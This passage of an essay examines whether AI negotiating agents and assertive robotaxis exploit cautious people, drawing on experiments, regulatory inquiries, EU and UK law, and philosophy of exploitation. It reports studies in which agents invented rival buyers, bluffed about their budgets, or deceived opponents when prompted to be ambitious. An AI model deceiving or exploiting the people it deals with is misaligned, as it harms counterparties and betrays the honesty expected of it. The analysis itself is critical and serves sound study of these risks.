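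The experiment is good evidence that open selfishness is a poor way to win cooperation from people who lose little by refusing. It is weaker evidence about exploiting caution, because nobody had much to fear from a failed round.

### Bargaining when delay is costly

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, one side did have more to fear. They had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points, over ten rounds, with either another student or an agent running on GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, they make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each refusal cuts the points to 60% of their previous value for the first player and 40% for the second. Delay therefore hurts the second player more, just as a crash hurts the more cautious driver more.

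Working backwards from the final stage shows how far the first player could push this. Someone who cares only about points should accept almost any final offer, so the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, which by then are worth 36 to that player. To avoid this, the second player has to offer the first player 60 points one stage earlier, since 60% of 60 is also 36. That leaves 40 points, which are worth 16 to the second player, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough.

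| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI opponent whose earnings could become someone's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Students' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered the AI less than they offered each other, but hardly anyone went as low as 16 points. GPT-5.4 did not go that low either, and when it moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. It made little use of its advantage over an opponent who stood to lose by waiting. These results show how one model behaves when its prompt gives it the rules and its role. An agent that a company had trained to maximise profit might make much lower opening offers.

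The second player cannot gain by refusing 40 points, because all 100 points a stage later are worth only 40, and the player gets them all only if the other side settles for nothing. Students facing the ordinary AI opponent nevertheless refused its opening offer in 18 of 130 rounds. Like the students who held out against extortionate programs, they gave up money to turn down an unequal split. Complete breakdowns were rarer with the AI than between humans, though this comparison is based on only 5 and 11 rounds, respectively.

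In the third group, each student had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI agent in the same role had earned against somebody else. Fu and colleagues think students in this group accepted more unequal offers because refusing could hurt another person. If so, a company could get better terms by having its agent mention the people it works for. But the students had read only that their own pay might depend on the AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought they would receive the agent's points themselves.

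### Resistance and deference

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various offers and refusals were, and paid them for matching the most common answer. Respondents considered it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a human's. The students in Osaka, however, refused humans and the ordinary AI opponent equally often. Fu and colleagues cite another experiment, by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI.

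Some people give way to machines out of misplaced respect rather than fear, which also benefits the company. In negotiation scenarios by Shen and Jin that Fu and colleagues describe, consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when haggling with an algorithm because they thought its prices were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

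The result closest to exploiting caution comes from a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang (also summarised by Fu and colleagues), in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over prices and quantities. Most outcomes resembled those between humans. But the suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers, not talk freely. The retailers may well have conceded more because they had more to lose, though the restriction on talking could also have mattered.

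Researchers have not settled whether a tough or a warm manner works better on people. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a human. For negotiations between humans, they cite one study in which warmth cost negotiators money when the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, and another in which displays of positive emotion won concessions. They also cite research by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Using anger on such people nearly fits the definition of exploiting caution, and an AI agent can express anger for hours without tiring.

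### When agents bargain with each other

Much of the research on negotiating agents tests them against other agents, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The results matter to the people the agents represent, but they are weak evidence about how a person would respond to pressure.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Cold or ruthless agents "tended to perform worse", Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Warm agents did better on every main measure. Dominant agents did well at claiming value for themselves, and an agent can be both warm and dominant.

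*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave buyer and seller agents different emotions. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.91%. Fearful buyers obtained larger price reductions than happy ones (0.174 against 0.101). A model that plays a fearful character loses nothing if the deal falls through, so this result doesn't show that fear is harmless in bargaining.

Bargaining breaks down far more often in some tasks than in others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and statistical trading programs. The trading programs made aggressive proposals that others often refused, yet they earned the most. The language models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted.

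In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees, then bought and sold their belongings without consulting them again. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

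Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by the employees who did so. The choice of model mattered more, but hardly anyone noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Drivers learned to resist a car that cut in because they could see it happening, but someone who does not notice a worse price has no reason to resist.

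Some agents also bluff without being told to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, one agent could consult a simulated user; in others, both agents had only written instructions. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but its agent misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to go to other buyers when the game had none. The extra misbehaviour persisted even when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", although the extra earnings disappeared.

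Pan and colleagues found no link between this misbehaviour and higher earnings, so inventing rivals does not seem to have worked against other agents. It might work better on a person anxious about losing the sale. In a conquest game in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), agents prompted to propose ambitious deals in their own favour deceived others significantly more often, although the prompt did not mention deception.

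### Rewarding only the price

Developers can also train an agent to bargain hard without telling it how. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a fairly small language model to buy 802 products from a software seller. Let B be the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price they agree on:

reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

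If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a price of $35 earns 15/20, or 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent tells the truth or on what the seller thinks of the exchange.

The agent first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers began to walk away, so it raised its offers a little. Later it lowered them again, but about 90% of the talks now ended in a deal because it had become better at persuading sellers to lower their prices. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and finally offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, although the agent could have paid another $26. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, made a binding bet so that he really could not pay more.

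Liu and colleagues then tested the agent on sellers with different characters. The table gives the average reward, with GPT-5.4 as an untrained comparison.

| Seller | Trained agent | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Pleading desperately for a higher price did the seller little good. The trained agent took no more from the begging seller than from the ordinary one, so there is no sign that it singled out the desperate. But it left most of the gains to sellers who refused to budge, which is hard for a frightened person to do. Pressure also led to fewer deals. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained agent closed 75% of deals, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, though it earned more than twice the reward.

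The same kind of reward could teach an agent to target hesitant people. Suppose the agent can ask for half of the gains from a deal, which everyone accepts, or invent a deadline and ask for 80%. Firm people accept the second demand 40% of the time and hesitant people 90% of the time. Inventing a deadline then earns the agent an average of 32% of the gains from firm people and 72% from hesitant ones, compared with 50% for the even split. An agent that can tell the two groups apart will learn to invent deadlines only for hesitant people. If it can't tell them apart and meets equal numbers of each, inventing a deadline earns 52% on average, so it will learn to do that with everyone.

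This has been argued but not yet shown for bargaining with people. Liu and colleagues tested their agent only against software. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also leaves bargaining with humans to future work, and warns that an agent trained against a single opponent may learn to exploit that opponent's habits. The reward used in that paper had a different flaw, in that walking away from a bad deal and accepting it both scored zero, and training made the agent less selective about which deals it took.

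A designer could reduce the agent's reward when it makes false claims or causes the other side losses, much as the courteous car's reward falls when it makes other drivers brake. False claims would be easier to penalise, because the training software has access to the agent's real budget. It is much harder to measure how much a seller needed the money than how hard a driver braked.

### What the law and developers rule out

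Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two prohibitions that bear on bargaining. One bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that violate them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

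Ordinary hard bargaining probably falls outside both prohibitions. A low offer or a real deadline doesn't deceive anyone or stop them from thinking clearly. Timidity is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and overpaying by a few euros is not significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

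The case would be different if a landlord's agent worked out that a tenant was too poor to move and used this to impose a ruinous rent. That would exploit an economic vulnerability and cause serious harm. The Act could still apply if nobody had programmed the agent to do this, because it covers effects as well as aims. The European Commission also recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training.

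An invented deadline is deceptive, but a shopper who loses €10 to one would struggle to show significant harm under Article 5. Older EU consumer law is more useful because it forbids traders to rush consumers by falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. That law doesn't protect a small supplier that bargains with a large company's agent. Europe has no rules written specially for AI models that transact on people's behalf, but these agents still have to follow general rules. Anthropic's claim in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet" is therefore only partly true there.

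Developers set their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it acts on, from everyone else it deals with. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI said it would not allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

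A policy like Anthropic's clearly prohibits the invented rival buyers, but a written policy does not guarantee that a model will comply. Pan and colleagues tested eight models, including two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and misbehaviour towards the other side roughly doubled across the whole set when a user was present. Honesty rules also don't stop an agent from pressuring a seller with a polite final offer that it means, and the agent can take most of the gains if the seller is too worried about losing the sale to refuse.

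## Waymo and Tesla cars set to drive more assertively

A car can put pressure on people without deceiving them by moving off first, much as a final offer can put pressure on an anxious seller. In 2025, people in San Francisco began to notice that driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, were moving off first more often. Waymo had made the change on purpose.

### From yielding to "confidently assertive"

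When two cars reach a four-way stop together, California law requires the driver on the left to let the one on the right go first. In practice, the more assertive driver often goes first. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an NPR interview transcript, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that Waymo's early cars always let the other driver go first in such a tie. Anyone who knew this could go first every time, as people did with the car that always backed off the one-lane bridge.

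Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo's cars had become more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

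There is a good case for some of this, because a car that hesitates on its turn confuses the driver waiting for it and delays everyone behind. But it is hard to tell whether Waymo wanted to stop inconveniencing other people or to give its customers faster rides. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown because they were not agile enough, and that she now takes them there. Bolder driving therefore earns Waymo money even on streets where the passive cars bothered nobody. Bindley reports no figures for how much disruption those cars had caused.

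Other people described the new style from outside the cars. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a tunnel when both changed lanes at the same time, and she compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off with the car beside it, apparently to avoid waiting its turn, and moments later changed lanes without signalling. Another Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had walked past its front on a crosswalk. "I was taken off guard," he said, and he guessed that the company had reprogrammed the cars to be more aggressive.

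These anecdotes show that the cars sometimes drove this way, but they are too few to establish how often it happened across a large fleet. People also probably notice inconsiderate driving more from a driverless car than from a human driver.

### Which manoeuvres break a rule

Bindley's article covers assertive driving and illegal driving together, though a manoeuvre is often one but not the other. A car can make someone give way without breaking the law, or break the law without leaving anyone else worse off.

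| Manoeuvre | Breaks a traffic rule? | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Going first at a four-way stop after arriving first | No | They lose nothing that was theirs |
| Setting off alongside another car before its own turn | Probably | The driver whose turn it was has to wait |
| Accelerating once a pedestrian has passed the front of the car | Probably not | A fright, but no lost time |
| Making a U-turn where a sign forbids it | Yes | Perhaps none |
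| Passing a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing | Yes | Danger to children |

A car that arrives first now goes first. Of the changes, Bindley described this one most clearly to NPR, and it is the easiest to defend, because the car is only taking its own turn instead of giving it away. Setting off before its turn would be bullying, like forcing a car off the one-lane bridge.

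Schreiber's case is less clear. He had already crossed in front of the car, so the car took no time or space from him. But someone who has heard a car accelerate just behind them may hurry next time, or wait at the kerb until it has gone. They would then be giving way out of fear, even though the car broke no rule in either encounter.

The U-turn happened in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, in September 2025. Two police officers were watching for drunk drivers when a Waymo made the turn in front of them, under a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. At the time, police in California could not cite a car without a driver.

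Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and that these rules sometimes conflict. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. Human drivers go round a delivery truck that blocks the lane, and Waymos now do too. This seems reasonable when the other lane is empty, but otherwise the Waymo is competing with an oncoming driver for a single gap, and the conflict between the rules does not determine which vehicle should wait.

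### What regulators investigated

The longest inquiry is about school buses. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. It noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened, which proved correct. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter in which Austin officials listed 19 such incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

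At least one of the cars that stopped for a school bus and then illegally drove on did so because of a human mistake, not impatience. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

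Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA had also opened an investigation in January, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that a different set of incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to bar Waymo from freeways from 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt at the construction site, and it restricted its freeway service in other states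 while it reviewed the cars' performance. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that, days after the ban, the company issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand.

All these inquiries concern broken rules or physical danger. The car that tried to pass a police officer may have been driving assertively, or it may have failed to understand what the officer was doing. The agencies have published nothing that connects the violations to the change in driving style, and none of them investigated whether the cars were making people give way.

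### What the injury figures show

On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had been in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or 841 fewer. They had been in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which works out to three instead of the expected 58. The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

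| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

This is strong evidence that the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. It also counts against the fear that the assertive style has made them much more dangerous. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so more than 60% of the total distance came later, when witnesses were describing bolder cars. The reduction in serious-injury crashes kept growing. Waymo had put it at 85% over the miles driven up to January 2025 and at 91% late that year. The comparison is rough, because the change of style has no exact date, the service has spread to new areas, and percentages based on three crashes are imprecise.

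Some other evidence is less favourable or too old to be conclusive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). All of those miles came before the new style drew attention. Quartz (2026) mentions the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways, so it has no bearing on the incidents that led to California's ban.

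### Why crash rates miss concessions

A crash happens only when both parties press on, so a low crash rate can mean that the car gives way or that everyone else does. Suppose one fleet presses on in 10% of its conflicts with people, who also press on 10% of the time. A second fleet always presses on, and people have learned to do so only 1% of the time. Each fleet crashes ten times in 1,000 conflicts, but people give way to the first fleet 90 times and to the second 990 times. If people became too frightened ever to press on, the second fleet would have no crashes in these conflicts.

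Nothing suggests that Waymo drives like the second fleet. The point is that its injury figures would look equally good if it did.

The way Waymo counts crashes widens this gap. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle, because police records of human crashes leave out cars that were not hit. This makes the comparison fair, but if a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard and is hit by a third car, the crash does not count against Waymo. The method would also miss the crash if a human driver had cut in.

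Researchers would have to record conflicts instead of crashes to find out who gives way. For each encounter in which two paths crossed at nearly the same time, they would need to know who had priority, who went first and how sharply the other party braked. Priority matters because a driver who brakes for a car with the right of way hasn't conceded anything. Waymo probably has most of this data already, since its cars track the vehicles and pedestrians around them. Alhuraish and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to measure how much room human drivers leave when they cut in front of a Waymo. The same method could be used to measure how much room a Waymo leaves when it cuts in front of a human driver.

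Waymo could use its software updates as a natural experiment, comparing the same junctions in the weeks before and after a change in driving style to see whether other people began to wait longer. This would also test Ludwick's explanation, since crash rates don't measure how much delay the old, passive cars caused either. If the bolder cars shortened the queues behind them and other drivers braked no harder, the company would have good evidence for its case.

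Fear is harder to observe. A pedestrian who steps back or starts to run may be frightened or just in a hurry, so researchers would have to ask some of them. To learn whether the cars exploit caution, they would also need to compare how much different people yield to the same manoeuvre. One sign would be if older pedestrians waited longer for Waymos than for ordinary cars at the same crossing, while younger ones waited equally long for both.

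Regulators do not collect this kind of data. California DMV's new rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company applying to carry the public to report its test mileage, its collisions, its own cars' braking events and, for fully driverless cars, any times they became immobilised, but not how often its cars made other people brake. A company could therefore improve its braking figures by having its cars brake less and making other road users brake more.

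### Tesla lets the owner choose

Waymo decides how its whole fleet drives, while Tesla owners choose a driving style from a menu in Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the person in the driver's seat has to supervise it and remains legally responsible.

By early 2022 the menu included a profile called "Assertive". Tesla said that in this profile the car would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often and might perform "rolling stops", passing a stop sign slowly without fully stopping. That January, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove the rolling stops. According to its recall report, a car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if the speed limit on every approach was 30 or below and the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists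 nearby. Tesla knew of no crash or injury caused by the feature.

A car can break a traffic rule without exploiting anyone's caution. Rolling stops were illegal, but Tesla had restricted them to junctions where no one was there to give way. The shorter following distance and extra lane changes affected other drivers far more, yet the recall left those features in place. A second recall in 2023, of about 363,000 cars, also dealt mostly with breaches of traffic rules, such as driving straight on from a turn-only lane.

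In October 2025, Tesla added a driving profile called "Mad Max". In the release notes, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than in the existing "Hurry" profile. The higher speeds may break the speed limit. Frequent lane changes are legal if each one is safe, but in dense traffic many of them depend on the driver behind slowing down, as do the merges of the planner that predicts a driver's braking. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about the profile and said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

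That same month, the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Like the school-bus inquiry, this investigation is about traffic violations, and it was still open the following spring (Bonifield, 2026, *California driverless vehicles traffic tickets*).

The two companies divide the choice, the gains and the risks differently:

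| | Waymo | Tesla with its owner driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the style | The company | The owner, from profiles that Tesla designed |
| Who saves time | Passengers, and the company through more rides | The owner |
| Who could be hurt in a crash | People outside the car, and passengers if there are any | People outside the car, the owner and any passengers |
| Who answers for a traffic violation | The company | The owner, as the driver |

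Tesla's arrangement is safer for other people in one respect. Owners who choose "Mad Max" are in the car, so they share the danger and can brake if a manoeuvre frightens them, which nobody can do in an empty Waymo. But other road users have no more say over an owner's choice of driving style than over a company's, and Tesla can sell a forceful style while the owner takes the blame for using it.

Letting owners choose also makes the cars harder to predict. Suppose that one Tesla in 20 always presses, the other 19 always yield, and other drivers can't tell them apart. Any given Tesla then has a 5% chance of pressing. In the game at the start, the bolder driver's threshold for yielding was 10% and the cautious driver's was 1%. So only the cautious driver gives way, and does so to all 20 cars, including the 19 that would have yielded. People can at least learn what to expect from a uniform fleet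 like Waymo's.

Tesla now also runs driverless cars. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 快科技, dates the opening of Tesla's Cybercab service in Austin to 4 September 2026. Nobody in a Cybercab can take over if it drives too boldly, so Tesla can hardly pass responsibility for its driving style to the person inside.

### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

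Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox all operate in Austin, which 快科技 describes as the only city with all three. In October 2026, one car from each company met on a street with vehicles parked along both sides, much like the two drivers between parked vans. The person who filmed them said the Waymo kept edging forward. Tesla's Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but after several attempts none of the three could get through. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) writes that pairs of robotaxis had blocked each other before, but that this was the first three-way standoff on film.

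Edging forward might well have worked on a nervous human driver, who would have squeezed in beside the parked cars or backed all the way out. It gained the Waymo nothing here, because a robotaxi has no fear to exploit and gives way to an assertive car only if it is programmed to. The Cybercab did give way by reversing, but with three vehicles in the street, that helps only if the others use the space.

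The cars did not crash either, because each stopped short of the others. Machines that can always stop in time have less reason to back down early, which makes a standoff more likely. Suppose the worst outcome is a long delay worth −2 to each car instead of a crash worth −10. In the two-car game, a car should then press if the other is more than 50% likely to yield, instead of more than 90%.

快科技 blames the deadlock on different companies' cars having no way to negotiate, whereas human drivers would have used eye contact or a wave. A shared radio message could replace those signals, and so could a convention, which needs no communication. On single-track roads in Britain, for example, the Highway Code advises drivers to give way to vehicles coming uphill and to reverse to a passing place if necessary.

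A convention helps only if the cars follow it. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that in November, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos. The rules already specified which lane each car should use.

### Whether the rules cover lawful pressure

Traffic law mostly states who has to yield, and it rarely gives anyone a right to go. California's rule for a tie at a four-way stop, for instance, requires the driver on the left to yield. The Highway Code's rules do not give anyone "the right of way in any circumstance", and drivers should always give way if that helps to avoid an incident. So even when it is a car's turn and others should give it priority, the car may not drive into someone who doesn't.

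This limits how far a car may go in defending its turn, but when it is nobody's turn, a car can still go first by looking less willing to stop than the person it meets.

British law comes closest to covering that kind of pressure. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for other people if this inconveniences them, even if the driver doesn't crash or speed. Prosecutors give examples such as flashing headlights to force the driver in front to give way, or using the wrong lane to get ahead of a queue.

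The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel "safely and legally", so inconsiderate driving would probably count against a machine as well. The Act also calls for a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's draft, on which it consulted in *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard equal to such drivers, who are better than average because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS, counts ten draft principles and gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments.

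The government based its principles partly on five themes in what people associate with good driving: controlling the vehicle, being aware of hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Interaction is listed separately from obeying the rules, so a car could in principle do well on one and badly on the other. Pressuring cautious people would fall under interaction. The responses the government summarises include anticipating what others will do and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. A planner that anticipates people's braking to take advantage of it would fit the first of these descriptions but not its intent.

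Much will depend on how examiners apply the "careful and competent" standard. *Automated vehicles* describes a framework for judging self-driving cars, which British agencies have adapted from the human driving test. In the human test, examiners mark people down for undue hesitation and for pulling out so that someone else has to slow down or swerve. Applied to self-driving cars, this would discourage both hesitating like the old Waymo at the four-way stop and merging by making others brake. The consultation also records one respondent's warning that human drivers may become more aggressive if self-driving cars are too cautious. People in the government's own workshops found "careful and competent" ambiguous. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses nearly the same phrase.

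California's rules for citing driverless cars are narrower. Since 1 July 2026, under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice to the company responsible for the car. The officers in San Bruno could now issue one. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed to endanger someone. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem.

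A notice requires a violation, however, and frightening someone is not one. Some kinds of pressure, such as following too closely and changing lanes unsafely, are already violations. The DMV can also act without a notice when it sees a danger to the public, as it did over the freeways. Neither measure covers driving that is legal and fairly safe but makes timid people wait, and California has no general offence of inconsiderate driving that would.

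The notices also don't apply to an owner who drives a Tesla in its "Mad Max" profile. California DMV doesn't define a car as autonomous if it needs a human to monitor it, so police would ticket the driver as usual, and again only for a violation. NHTSA has power over the profile itself because it can order a recall if a car's design creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but that test also concerns danger rather than who gives way.

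If an officer had been at the crosswalk when the Waymo accelerated behind Schreiber, the officer would probably have had no violation to put on a notice. A British examiner watching the same car could at least have asked whether a careful driver would have waited another second.

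## When taking a concession from a cautious person is wrong

A driver who waits for a pushy car has usually made a sensible choice. In the unequal game of chicken, the human scored −1 for yielding and −100 for a crash, so anyone who yielded would do the same again. The car's owner could say that the car took only what the driver was willing to give. Philosophers have debated this kind of defence for decades, mostly in discussions of sweatshops and price gouging, and most who write about exploitation are unconvinced by it.

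### Unfair gains from willing people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. One of its examples is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is far better off than without the water, but worse off than if the price had been fair. So a person can prefer a deal to no deal and still have a complaint about its terms.

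A fair price is hard to define. An equal split of the gains doesn't work as a standard, because a hiker who values staying alive at $1 million gets 99.9% of the gains even at a price of $1,000. By that standard, the seller would be the victim. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed the price that the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or from undue pressure on them. Similarly, John Locke thought in 1661 that it was unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100.

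The driver behind the merging car is in much the same position as Locke's captain. In the toy version of that merge, the car took 2 units of road from the bolder driver and 8 from the more cautious one, though the two differed only in caution. Measured on each driver's own scale, the bolder driver lost 2 points and the cautious one lost 48. If a fair price doesn't depend on how desperate the buyer is, the amount of road the car can fairly take shouldn't depend on how frightened the driver is.

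The merging car is also harder to defend than the water seller. The hiker was already lost when the seller came along, but the driver had plenty of room until the car took some of it. This difference matters for what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which says that if someone has a right to walk away from a deal, making the deal can't be morally worse than walking away, as long as both sides benefit and consent and no one else is harmed. For example, we don't blame people who stay at home after a natural disaster, so it seems odd to blame someone who drives in to sell generators at an inflated price.

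Most theorists of exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, but it has some force for bargaining agents. When an agent honestly offers a low price, the seller is free to refuse and is no worse off than if the agent had never made contact. The claim does not apply to the merging car, because the driver who gives way would have been better off if the car had not been there.

Wertheimer's critics point out that pressure doesn't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller has done nothing wrong. Some philosophers therefore ask where the vulnerability came from. Hillel Steiner holds that a gain is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible, so taking extra road from a driver who was born timid would not count. Robert Goodin argues that we ought to protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. Goodin's view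 suits traffic better, because roads are open to anyone who can use them safely, however timid they are.

Nicholas Vrousalis does not think exploitation has to be unfair. On his account, exploiters enrich themselves by getting others to act out of regard for the exploiters' power over them. A driver who lets a lorry through because of its size would then be a victim even if the lorry had priority. Richard Arneson objects that using someone's vulnerability is hard to condemn when the benefits are divided fairly. The lorry is a good example, since the driver has lost nothing. We therefore still have to ask who had the better claim.

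A company may be exploiting cautious drivers even if it never meant to single them out and no line of the merging car's program mentions them. On Benjamin Ferguson's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, exploiters gain unfairly and either believe that the gain wrongs the other person or ought to believe it. A car has no such beliefs, but its developers do. Developers who have seen the figures of 2 and 8 cannot claim ignorance, and those who never tested the car on timid drivers may be negligent.

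Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that unfairness cannot be what makes exploitation wrong, though most philosophers think it is. Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that we object to exploitation because we think it shameful to take advantage of someone's vulnerability and degrading to have it done to us, even though exploitation is not wrong by definition. That would explain why people resent losing three seconds to a car that cuts in, when they would barely notice losing the same time at a traffic light.

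### What counts as a threat

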